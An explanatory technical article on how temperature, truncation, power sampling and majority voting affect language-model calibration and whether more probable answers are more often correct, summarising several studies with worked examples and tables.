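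Changing the temperature can also change which of two complete texts is more probable. Suppose each step has two options. Text A starts with a token at probability 0.6 and continues with one at 0.5, while text B starts with a token at 0.4 and continues with one at 0.8. At temperature 1, B is more probable, at 0.32 against 0.30. At temperature 0.5, the first tokens move to 0.69 and 0.31. A's second token stays at 0.5 and B's rises to 0.94, so A is now more probable, at 0.35 against 0.29.

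The order of answers can also change, as in the version of the Australian example where lowering the temperature put Sydney ahead of Canberra. The most common answer in low-temperature samples may therefore differ from the most common answer at a higher temperature.

### Agreement falls while accuracy stays level

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* measured several of these effects in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. The model answered each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, producing 29,600 forecasts. With each forecast, it stated a probability of being right. Another language model decided which answers were equivalent and which were correct.

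| Measure | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples giving the most common answer | 66% | 30% |
| Different answers per question | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Accuracy of a single sample | about 37% | 33% |
| Average stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |

Agreement fell steadily over the whole temperature range, but accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of 1.6. Above that, the model began to produce some malformed replies, and at 2.0 the researchers could extract an answer from only 92% of all replies.

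Accuracy can stay level while agreement falls because a higher temperature makes each question's most common answer less frequent, whether that answer is right or wrong. This lowers accuracy on questions where the most common answer is right and raises it on questions where that answer is wrong, since some of the answers sampled in its place are correct. In this experiment, the losses and gains nearly cancelled.

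The stated confidence was about 13 points too high on average at most temperatures, and its ECE stayed between roughly 0.11 and 0.15. A related experiment on a 32-billion-parameter version of the model suggests why temperature had so little effect. When the researchers forced that model to answer without reasoning, it stated almost the same confidence as it had with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. The stated confidence seems to depend mostly on the question, so changing the reasoning has little effect on it.

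Unlike the forecasting experiment, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of agreement. It tested models that read two responses to a prompt and decide which is better. The researchers used the share of samples that gave the most common verdict as the confidence, and varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5. For most of the models, ECE was highest at temperature 0, lowest at 0.7, and somewhat higher again above 0.7.

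At temperature 0 the vote share is always 100%, so the ECE equals the error rate. A judge that is right 65% of the time has an ECE of 0.35, no matter how well its own probabilities match its accuracy.

The two studies are consistent if agreement starts above accuracy and falls below it as the temperature rises. In the forecasting experiment, agreement was 29 points above the accuracy of a single sample at temperature 0.2 and three points below it at 2.0. The best-calibrated temperature should be near the one where average agreement equals average accuracy. It is probably lower than the temperature where agreement equals single-sample accuracy, because agreement describes the most common answer, which is likely to be right more often than a single sample. Even at the best-calibrated temperature, agreement may be too high on some questions and too low on others.

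A temperature of 0.7 isn't right for every judge. With ten samples at that setting, Radharapu and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.224 for a Llama 70B judge and 0.198 for a Qwen 32B judge on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The Llama judge was overconfident and would need a higher temperature, while the Qwen judge was underconfident and would need a lower one. Raising the temperature can't always remove overconfidence, because with two possible verdicts the winning share can't fall below 50%, and with ten samples it averages about 62% even when both verdicts are equally likely.

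### What truncation removes

Cutting off unlikely tokens can improve text by removing small risks that add up over many steps. If tokens that would spoil the text hold 2% of the probability at every step, the chance of avoiding them for 100 steps is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 13%.

The same truncation can remove the only sign that a model was uncertain. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 91% on one question and 99.9% on another, and each answer is one token long. With top-p at 0.9, the decoder keeps only the top answer in both cases, so all samples agree and the processed probability is one. If the model is calibrated, about one in eleven answers like the first is wrong. Drawing more samples can't distinguish questions like the first from questions like the second, but the raw log-probabilities still can.

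Min-p at 0.1 also removes the runner-up in a two-answer question once its probability falls below about 9%. Top-k at 50 rarely removes a serious competing answer, because such an answer is nearly always among the 50 most probable tokens.

The same top-p setting can also hide different amounts of uncertainty at different temperatures. In the earlier example, with token probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, a top-p of 0.85 keeps three tokens at temperature 1 and four at temperature 2 if the software applies temperature first. A min-p of 0.1 keeps four tokens at temperature 1 and all five at temperature 2. *p-less Sampling* (2025) proposes a cutoff based on the entropy of the token probabilities, so the cutoff adapts as the probabilities spread out.

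### When unlikely tokens are mostly mistakes

How much truncation helps depends on whether the unlikely tokens it removes are mistakes. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, using reasoning problems with a single right answer. They gave models the reference solutions one token at a time and recorded how highly each model ranked the actual next token. They grouped the steps by the probability of the top-ranked token, which they call the model's confidence at that step.

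When a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave its top token a probability above 80%, that token matched the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second-ranked token matched 3.9% of the time. When the top token's probability was low, tokens of every rank matched less often than a high-probability top token did.

Matching the reference is a strict test because a valid rewording counts as an error, so Li and colleagues also looked at final answers. They had a model sample only at steps where its confidence fell within a certain range and choose greedily at all others. Sampling only at the least confident steps produced few new answers and didn't improve the accuracy of a majority vote. The largest improvements came from sampling at steps where confidence was between 30% and 60%.

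They conclude that very low confidence during reasoning usually means the model can't identify a good way to continue, not that it has many. They also found that outputs with more low-probability tokens were correct less often. That pattern alone is weaker evidence, because hard problems would cause both the unlikely tokens and the wrong answers.

Truncation helped small models most. The table shows majority-vote accuracy over 32 samples at temperature 1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

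| Setting | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 38.6% | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| Top-k | 41.9% | 73.9% | 81.0% |
| Top-p | 43.6% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| Min-p | 46.6% | 76.6% | 81.2% |

Li and colleagues also designed a cutoff based on correctness. They fitted a curve that predicts how often a token with a given probability matches the reference, then removed tokens whose predicted chance of matching was below 5%. This brought the smallest model to 47.1%, only slightly better than min-p.

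These tests measured the votes' accuracy, not their calibration, but results for a larger reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, suggest the effect on calibration. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 48.7% of the model's individual samples were right, while a vote over 32 samples was right 92.6% of the time. The right answer's average share of the vote was therefore far below the vote's accuracy. The researchers then made the model pick its top token whenever that token's probability was below 30%. The share of right samples rose to 55.2%, the average number of different answers fell from 15.1 to 13.3, and the vote's accuracy stayed the same.

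In this case, the extra agreement brought the vote share closer to the vote's accuracy. On questions where the leading answer is often wrong, extra agreement would make overconfidence worse. The effect of truncation on calibration therefore depends on whether the vote share was below or above the vote's accuracy before truncation.

### When unlikely tokens include good answers

Many requests have a large number of valid answers, which makes unlikely tokens harder to dismiss. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. This consistency reflects a tendency of the model and doesn't make Valparaíso a better answer than any other city.

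The paper defines "calibration" in its own way, as whether a model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones and spreads its probability evenly among the valid ones. To test the ranking, the researchers tried possible next tokens, down to about rank 80,000, at one step of a story by a Qwen3.5 model. They completed each text greedily and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the list, so a strict cutoff excluded many valid continuations and a loose one let in many invalid ones.

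A cutoff that allowed only valid tokens at the first two steps produced more varied text than the standard methods. On a measure of how much the outputs differed in meaning, it scored 0.40, against 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The researchers had tuned the standard methods to produce the most variety while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid. The scores varied considerably between prompts, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

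In some tasks, the model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones, but the sampling method keeps too many or too few of them. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, a rule that was given the number of valid next tokens at each step and kept that many of the most probable tokens worked perfectly. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because no fixed setting matched that number at every step.

A model can give equally valid outputs very different probabilities, and raising the temperature doesn't solve this. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Olmo 3 7B for random sequences of digits, all of which should be equally likely. The model gave a few sequences probabilities orders of magnitude higher than the rest. A higher temperature spread the probability more evenly, but much of it went to outputs that weren't valid sequences.

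They also prove a limit for a simplified case in which all texts have the same length, valid tokens rank first, and token probabilities shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If the temperature is low enough to keep nearly all outputs valid, each step with more than one valid token at least halves the effective fraction of valid texts that the model uses. After ten such steps, this fraction is at most about 0.1%.

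When agreement between sampled answers is used to measure confidence, disagreement at a high temperature can come from real alternatives or from nonsense, because low-probability tokens are sampled more often. Counting malformed outputs helps distinguish the two, but low-probability tokens can also lead to fluent wrong answers.

### Probability and quality after preference tuning

An older result shows why the average probability of a decoder's outputs is a poor guide to their quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models tuned to human preferences. In this kind of training, a reward model scores each text $y$ for quality, and the ideal tuned model has the distribution

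$$\log p_+(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z_+,$$

where $p$ is the model before tuning, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_+$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Over a large set of samples from the tuned model, the average of $\log p_+$ is almost constant. If one such set has a higher average $\log p$, it must therefore have a lower average reward.

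Tan and colleagues tested this with a tuned version of Llama 2 7B. They generated about 50,000 texts with several truncation methods at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, and recorded each text's reward and its probability under the pre-tuning model. Average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across large sets of texts, but the rank correlation across individual texts was +0.38.

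The opposite signs are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are compared with each other. Within a setting, more probable texts tended to get higher rewards, but the settings that produced more probable text on average, such as low temperatures, got lower rewards. A user therefore can't tell which of two decoder settings gives better outputs by comparing their average log-probabilities. The reward was a model's judgment of helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how probability relates to correctness.

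The experiment also suggests that rescaling at every step distorts the probabilities of whole texts only a little. Tan and colleagues used a procedure that accepts or rejects ordinary samples so that the results follow a distribution normalised once over complete texts, and it accepted over 95% of the samples. Kempton and Burrell found a large distortion for temperature and top-k, so its size may depend on the model and on how researchers measure it.

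### Temperature as a repair

Preference tuning often makes a model too sure of its answers, but a temperature above one may restore its calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model trained with RLHF was badly calibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%.

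One can apply the correction to recorded probabilities without generating text at temperature 2.5. This avoids the malformed replies that appeared at high temperatures in the forecasting experiment.

The formula for preference tuning shows when such a repair can work. If the reward were proportional to $\log p$, tuning would raise the original probabilities to a power, and for one-token answers a single temperature would undo the change exactly. If the reward favours some answers for other reasons, tuning can change how the answers rank by probability, and no temperature can restore the original ranking. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

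The later studies below give reason to doubt that the repair works generally, although they didn't repeat the 2022 test. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, instruction tuning harmed the calibration of Gemma 3 4B far more than that of Llama 3.1 70B, so one temperature is unlikely to suit both.

A correction may also fail on new kinds of questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* adjusted the token probabilities of Qwen3 8B with isotonic regression, which is more flexible than a single temperature because it can fit any curve that keeps scores in the same order. The ECE was still 0.270 on competition mathematics unlike the training problems. The token probabilities were summarised over whole responses, which is a harder case than the probability of one short answer.

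Adjusting the temperature also does little to improve ranking. For the Llama 70B judge on JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.515 for the unadjusted probabilities and 0.516 after temperature scaling, both barely better than chance.

The adjustment also cannot show how often a reasoning model's runs disagree, because it only rescales the probability of the answer each run reached. The 2022 result is good evidence that a temperature can correct one model's probabilities, but another model needs its own temperature fitted on labelled answers, with 2.5 as only a starting guess.

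## Deciding whether a more probable answer is more likely to be right

Whether a user should trust the answer with the higher raw log-probability depends on where the answers came from. Sequence probability can be a good guide when comparing answers to different questions and still fail in three other comparisons: between two answers to the same question, between averages over many answers from two settings of one decoder, and between such averages from two different decoders.

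Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question five times each, with these log-probabilities:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | −10, −12, −16, −18 | −14 |
| Hard question | −44 | −40, −42, −46, −48 |

If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random from all ten answers to the two questions, the right one has the higher log-probability 80% of the time, an AUROC of 0.80. If we draw both from the same question, this happens 50% of the time, no better than chance. Easy questions tend to have short answers with few uncertain steps, which raises the log-probability of every answer to them, right or wrong. Among answers to one question, differences in log-probability may come mostly from wording and length.

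Picking the most probable answer to each question gives one right answer and one wrong one, so accuracy is 50%, the same as for random picks, while the average log-probability rises from −29 to −25. A lower temperature or a different decoder that always returned these two answers would produce more probable text without being right more often.

### How Zenn and Geiping tested the four comparisons

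Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, made all four comparisons with the same models and benchmarks. They ran 14 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters: base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 in four sizes, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo 3. They used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks:

- MATH500: competition mathematics
- GPQA: graduate-level science
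- MMLU: here abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy
- MedQA: medical exam questions
- HumanEval: programming
- IFEval: instructions that a program can check, such as a required format

Four of the eight decoders change the token probabilities at each step: low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p, and ε-sampling, which removes tokens below a fixed probability. Beam search and best-of-N look for the most probable text, and best-of-N does this by drawing N samples and returning the one with the highest sequence probability. The last two sample approximately from the power distribution, which raises the probabilities of complete texts to a power.

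| Comparison | What Zenn and Geiping computed |
|---|---|
| Between questions | They sorted one decoder's outputs on a benchmark by log-probability, split them into ten equal groups, and correlated the groups' average log-probability with their accuracy ($r$) |
| Between answers to one question | They drew 32 samples per question at temperature 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness ($\rho$) |
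| Between settings of one decoder | They checked whether log-probability and accuracy moved in the same direction between the decoder's two most extreme settings |
| Between decoders | They took each decoder at its most accurate setting and compared its log-probability and accuracy with those of sampling at temperature 0.25 |

The grouped correlation $r$ measures how steadily accuracy rises with log-probability, but not how well log-probability separates right answers from wrong ones. If accuracy rose by one percentage point per group, from 50% to 59%, and the groups were evenly spaced in log-probability, $r$ would be 1 while AUROC would be only 0.53. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations over individual answers. These followed the same pattern but were less extreme.

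### Between questions

More probable outputs were usually right more often. Probability and correctness were positively correlated for nearly all the post-trained models. The strongest correlations were on MATH500, where the largest Qwen3 base model's was almost perfect. The correlations depended on the benchmark and the model but hardly on the decoder, except for beam search, perhaps because the software corrected its scores for length. Someone with a batch of answers can therefore often use log-probability to decide which ones to check first, even without knowing the decoder's settings. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens barely changed the rank correlations, so they can't be explained only by easy answers being shorter.

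On IFEval, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative for the base models, often strongly, and slightly positive for the post-trained ones. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models have seen few examples of instruction following, or that they can't distinguish likely replies that follow the formatting rules from likely replies that break them. An instruction to avoid commas, for instance, makes a correct reply less like the ordinary text from which a base model learned its probabilities.

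Log-probability was also a better guide to correctness where the model was more accurate. Across all combinations of model, decoder and benchmark, accuracy correlated with $r$ at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. The combinations cluster by benchmark, so this evidence comes from six kinds of task rather than hundreds of independent cases. The pattern still matters for developers who want to train a model on its own most probable outputs, because a model that is usually wrong on a task could reinforce its mistakes. When Zenn and Geiping tried such training on the Qwen3 base models, it often helped on MATH500 and had mixed results elsewhere.

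Different methods may explain why Zenn and Geiping found weak results for base models while Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues showed the models five solved examples and measured the share of samples that gave the same answer. Zenn and Geiping gave no examples and measured the probability of one complete text, which depends on its wording as well as its answer.

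### Between answers to one question

For answers to the same question, the correlations ($\rho$) between probability and correctness were centred on zero in both base and post-trained models. Only MATH500 had a positive average. Some questions had clearly positive correlations and others clearly negative ones, but much of this variation could be chance, because $\rho$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 with 32 samples and no real relationship. A user who doesn't know the right answer also can't tell whether the correlation for their question is positive or negative.

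The correlation tended to be higher on questions where more of the samples were right, although the ranges overlapped widely. Probability therefore tends to be least useful for choosing an answer on the questions the model gets wrong most often. The lack of a consistent relationship between probability and correctness may explain why Zenn and Geiping got worse results when they weighted votes by probability than when they counted them equally.

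These samples were generated at a temperature of 0.25, which makes improbable tokens rare, so the result is about choosing between fairly probable texts. Samples at temperature 1 include more texts that an improbable token has spoiled, and probability may be better at identifying those.

### Between settings and between decoders

Changing a decoder's setting almost always changed the average log-probability of its texts, but the setting that produced more probable texts was less accurate about as often as it was more accurate. Zenn and Geiping found no decoder whose more probable texts were consistently more accurate, or consistently less accurate, across models and benchmarks. They conclude that users have to tune the settings for each combination of decoder, model and task.

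Many decoders produced text that was both more probable and more accurate than sampling at temperature 0.25, especially on MATH500. None did so reliably on every benchmark, even though Zenn and Geiping chose each decoder's best setting after seeing the results. The power samplers consistently produced more probable text, but it wasn't always more accurate. Top-k, top-p and ε-sampling often produced text that was less probable but more accurate.

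Zenn and Geiping's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more favourable to power sampling. It says that power samplers often produce texts that are both more probable and more correct than the low-temperature baseline's, while beam search and best-of-N often produce texts that are more probable but less correct. The June 2026 full text doesn't support such a clear contrast. It reports no consistent difference in accuracy between best-of-N and the power samplers, and its beam search outputs were usually less probable than the baseline's. The full text's more cautious conclusions are more reliable because it contains the measurements.

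The main experiments limited outputs to 3,072 tokens and turned off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. With that mode on, the models often reached the limit before answering. The study therefore provides little evidence about how these comparisons would turn out for current reasoning models.

### Picking the most probable of many samples

Best-of-N depends entirely on comparing answers to the same question, so Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that it should rarely help. But in *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that it did help when they drew 64 samples per question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. The last column of the table is for their power sampler, also called Power-SMC.

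| Model and benchmark | One sample, temperature 1 | One sample, temperature 0.25 | Most probable of 64 | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 64.0% | 72.0% | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 21.7% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 59.7% | 64.0% |
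| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GPQA | 23.2% | 27.8% | 32.3% | 33.3% |

Selecting among 64 samples by probability always beat taking a single sample at temperature 1, probably because it discards the spoiled texts. Lowering the temperature prevents many spoiled texts and needs only one sample. It achieved most of the same improvement in five of the six cases, and on HumanEval with Qwen2.5 7B it did better than selection.

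Choosing the most probable sample was much less accurate than taking a majority vote over the same samples in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026), which used 40 samples per question from Qwen2.5 3B, a smaller model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the most probable sample was correct 42.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the vote. On a set of arithmetic problems, the figures were 45.3% and 97.3%. The right answer was therefore usually the most common one, but the most probable single text often gave a different answer. Ranking samples by average log-probability per token gave 43.0% on GSM8K, so a bias toward short texts can't be the main cause.

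As with a wide beam, the log-probability of the selected text is also a poorer measure of confidence than that of a random sample.

### How power samplers work

Power sampling favours probable texts without always returning the most probable one. Zenn and Geiping show that the power distribution with exponent $\alpha$ is the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid x)] + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathcal{H}(q),$$

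where $\mathcal{H}(q)$ is the entropy of $q$ over complete texts. As $\alpha$ grows, the entropy counts for less, and the distribution concentrates on the mode.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced a way to draw from this distribution approximately, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. With $\alpha = 4$, their procedure is:

1. Add a block of 192 tokens to the text, sampled at temperature 0.25.
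2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, again at temperature 0.25.
3. Replace the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with the probability given below. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rewrites, then return to step 1, until the text is complete.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}\; g(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\; g(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$

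where $g(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. The sum over all possible texts would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If the two texts are equally easy to propose from each other, the procedure always accepts a more probable rewrite, and accepts one that is half as probable one time in 16.

With enough rewrites, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. Ten rewrites per block only approximate it, and Karan and Du estimate that even this takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. The rewrites also have to happen one after another, and in tests by Azizi and colleagues, the method took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

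Power-SMC takes only 1.5 to 3.1 times as long because it generates 64 candidates in parallel. It occasionally replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. It samples each token at temperature $1/\alpha$ and multiplies the candidate's weight by $Z_{1/\alpha}(s)$, the sum that temperature sampling divides by at that step. With $\alpha = 4$, this factor is 0.66 if the next token has two options at 90% and 10%, and 0.125 if it has two at 50% each. Without the copying, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 76.2% to 72.6%. A third sampler, by Ji and colleagues, instead generates possible continuations to estimate how much probable text lies beyond each option.

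### How much accuracy improves

Karan and Du report that power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% with ordinary sampling to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the model reached after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini's score rose from 21.3% to 73.2%.

Most of this improvement doesn't require power sampling. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 gave more than half of the gain in eight of the nine pairings of a model with a benchmark that has definite right answers. Baseline scores also vary widely between studies. For Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, Karan and Du report 21.3%, but other researchers measured 40.5% and 51.8%. The size of the reported gain may depend as much on the test setup as on the sampler.

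The gain over low-temperature sampling is more informative. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a different paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran Karan and Du's procedure and averaged the results of eight runs. The table shows this gain in percentage points.

| Model | Study | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Karan and Du | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.5 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | +5.1 | +2.5 | −0.1 |
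| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Karan and Du | +5.8 | +6.1 | +3.6 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | +4.8 | +4.0 | −0.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Karan and Du | +3.0 | +14.7 | +7.1 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | +3.8 | +2.7 | −0.7 |

The gain on mathematics remains, the gain on programming shrinks, and the gain on GPQA disappears. GPQA's test set has only 198 questions, so a difference of three or four points in a single run could easily be due to chance.

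Zhou and colleagues also improved the procedure by changing where the rewrites start. A random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, but the important choices, such as the method of proof, come at only a few points. They therefore start rewrites mainly where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. In a test on MATH500, rewriting from the points with the largest rises produced more varied final answers than rewriting from those with the smallest. The new version beat low temperature on GPQA for all five models, but by at most 2.4 points. It also beat best-of-N in 11 of 12 comparisons where both used about the same number of tokens.

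Sharpening can also hurt models that have learned to reason at length. Azizi and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B solved 46.8% of HumanEval with ordinary sampling, 45.7% with Karan and Du's sampler and 40.8% at temperature 0.25. They suggest that sharpening from the first token makes the model finish its reasoning too early. Power-SMC, which raised the exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens, reached 50.6%.

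### When sharpening helps

Whether a higher exponent helps on a particular question depends on how probability and correctness are related among the answers to that question. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance that a draw from the power distribution is right. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove that

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\bigl(\text{correctness},\, \log p(y \mid x)\bigr) = P(\alpha)\,\bigl(1-P(\alpha)\bigr)\,\delta(\alpha).$$

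Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity $\delta$ is the average log-probability of right answers minus that of wrong answers, with both averages taken under the current power distribution. Raising the exponent slightly raises average correctness if $\delta$ is positive and lowers it if $\delta$ is negative. It has no effect if the model is always right or always wrong.

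In the example about the capital of Australia, Canberra had a probability of 0.60, split among four wordings at 0.15 each, while "Sydney" had 0.40. The log-probabilities are −1.90 for each Canberra wording and −0.92 for "Sydney", so $\delta$ is −0.98. The slope at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.98), or about −0.24. This matches the earlier result that Canberra's share falls to 0.36 at an exponent of 2. At an exponent of 4, the share falls to 0.07.

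For a whole benchmark, the slope is the average of the slopes for the separate questions. The correlation between probability and correctness across questions doesn't enter the formula, so a model's log-probabilities can reliably separate easy questions from hard ones even when power sampling gains nothing. This fits the experiments. Power sampling beat low temperature on MATH500, where right answers to a question tended to be more probable than wrong ones. It brought almost no gain in the repeated runs on GPQA, where probability predicted correctness between questions but not within them.

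As the exponent $\alpha$ grows very large, $\delta$ approaches the log-probability of the most probable right text minus that of the most probable wrong text. If the most probable text overall is wrong, a high enough exponent must eventually hurt accuracy, even if a small increase helps at first. Karan and Du found the highest accuracy on MATH500 at $\alpha = 4$, with fairly stable results at all values above 2. They warn that maximising likelihood isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

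An exponent that works well on average can work poorly on some questions. Xiao and colleagues tried exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 questions from MATH500. Accuracy was highest at 16 on one question and already perfect at 2 on another. Using the best exponent for each question would have given accuracy 17 points higher than using 4 for every question, and 13 points higher than using 2. Each run had only 16 responses per question, so some of this gap may come from picking the luckiest result.

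They then built a sampler that adjusts the exponent for each question. Since it has no access to the correct answers, it uses agreement between samples instead and raises the exponent if the answers with more agreement are also more probable. On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 74.8% with a fixed exponent to 81.4%. The sampler ends with a majority vote over its samples, which may account for part of the gain. If most samples share a mistake, the sampler could also adjust the exponent in the wrong direction.

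### Why more probability on right answers can produce worse results

The covariance formula describes the accuracy of a single draw, but a decision based on several draws can get worse even while single draws get better. Suppose each of three questions has one right and one wrong answer, and the right answers have probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10%. A single draw is right 40% of the time on average, and the right answer is more common on two questions. If sharpening changes the probabilities to 95%, 30% and 5%, a single draw is right 43% of the time on average, but the right answer is more common on only one question.

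Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in real models. In one representative case, sharpening raised the average probability of right answers from 43.3% to 46.4%, but their average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2.

One experiment tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming, olympiad mathematics and university physics. For each problem, it drew eight samples at temperature 1 with top-k at 50 and chose an answer by consensus, first with equal weights and then with weights that imitate a power distribution with $\alpha = 4$. The power weights gave worse results in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest drop was for Nemotron 4B on mathematics, from 34.1% to 15.7%. A single sample from that model was right 21.5% of the time,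 so the power-weighted vote did worse than taking one sample. On programming, the power weights improved two of the three models by less than two percentage points.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons. First, power weights apply to individual texts, so one very probable wrong text can outweigh several moderately probable right ones, as "Sydney" outweighs the four Canberra wordings. Second, the same exponent has very different effects on different problems. Setting $\alpha = 4$ multiplies the more probable text's relative weight by 4.5 when two texts differ by 0.5 in log-probability, and by more than three million when they differ by 5.

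These results don't show that a true power sampler would do as badly. The researchers reweighted eight ordinary samples and drew none from the power distribution. Long texts often differ by several units of log-probability, so one sample can get nearly all the weight, and the method then in effect picks the most likely of the eight. Yang and colleagues prove that the reweighted shares approach the true ones as the number of samples grows, but eight may be far too few. They also checked the weighting against repeated power sampling and got the same answer on 99.55% of questions. That check doesn't validate the weighting of ordinary samples, because it used weighted candidates from Power-SMC, which had already been sampled to target the power distribution.

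Their remedy weights each sample by its rank among the eight instead of its log-probability, and limits how much extra weight the top ranks can get. This beat equal weights in five of the nine combinations and tied in one. The largest gain was 1.5 points and the largest loss was 1.0. Limiting the influence of probability removed nearly all of the harm, but was only slightly better than ignoring probability.

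## Reading confidence from self-consistency votes

Self-consistency is the usual name for majority voting when the model reasons before it answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to improve accuracy. The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that developers now also use the winning answer's share of the vote as a measure of confidence, for instance to decide when to send a question to another model or decline to answer it.

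People who use self-consistency voting to improve accuracy often lower the temperature or cut off unlikely tokens, and the studies below used temperatures from 0.25 to 1. The vote shares therefore reflect the sampling distribution, which may differ from the model's own distribution.

### What a vote share estimates

The winner's share is easy to confuse with the chance that a second vote would have the same winner, and with the chance that the winner is right. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and is calibrated on questions like this, so that the first answer is right on 60% of them and the second on the other 40%. At temperature 1, the quantities are:

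| Samples per vote | Winner's average share | Votes won by the 60% answer | Chance that a second vote agrees | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 68% | 57% | 54% |
| 25 | 62% | 85% | 74% | 57% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 96% | 60% |

A single sample is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A majority vote over 25 samples picks the more probable answer in about 85% of runs, so it is right 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 57% of the time. With more samples, repeated votes agree almost always, but the winner is still right at most 60% of the time. A developer who reruns a vote and gets the same winner learns that the vote is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

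The table also shows that the winner's share is biased upward in small votes. The share exceeds the winner's accuracy by 17 percentage points with five samples and by about five points with 25.

At temperature 0.5, the more probable answer has a 69% chance of being sampled, and a vote over 25 samples picks it in about 98% of runs. That answer is still right only 60% of the time.

A 60% share can also be far below the chance that the winning answer is right, as it was for base models that reasoned step by step. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues calculate in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) that a vote of 40 samples is right about 90% of the time if the right answer has a probability of 60% on every question and one wrong answer has the rest. The votes look the same whether the share is too high or too low, so finding out which is true for a given model and task requires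 checking answers against the truth.

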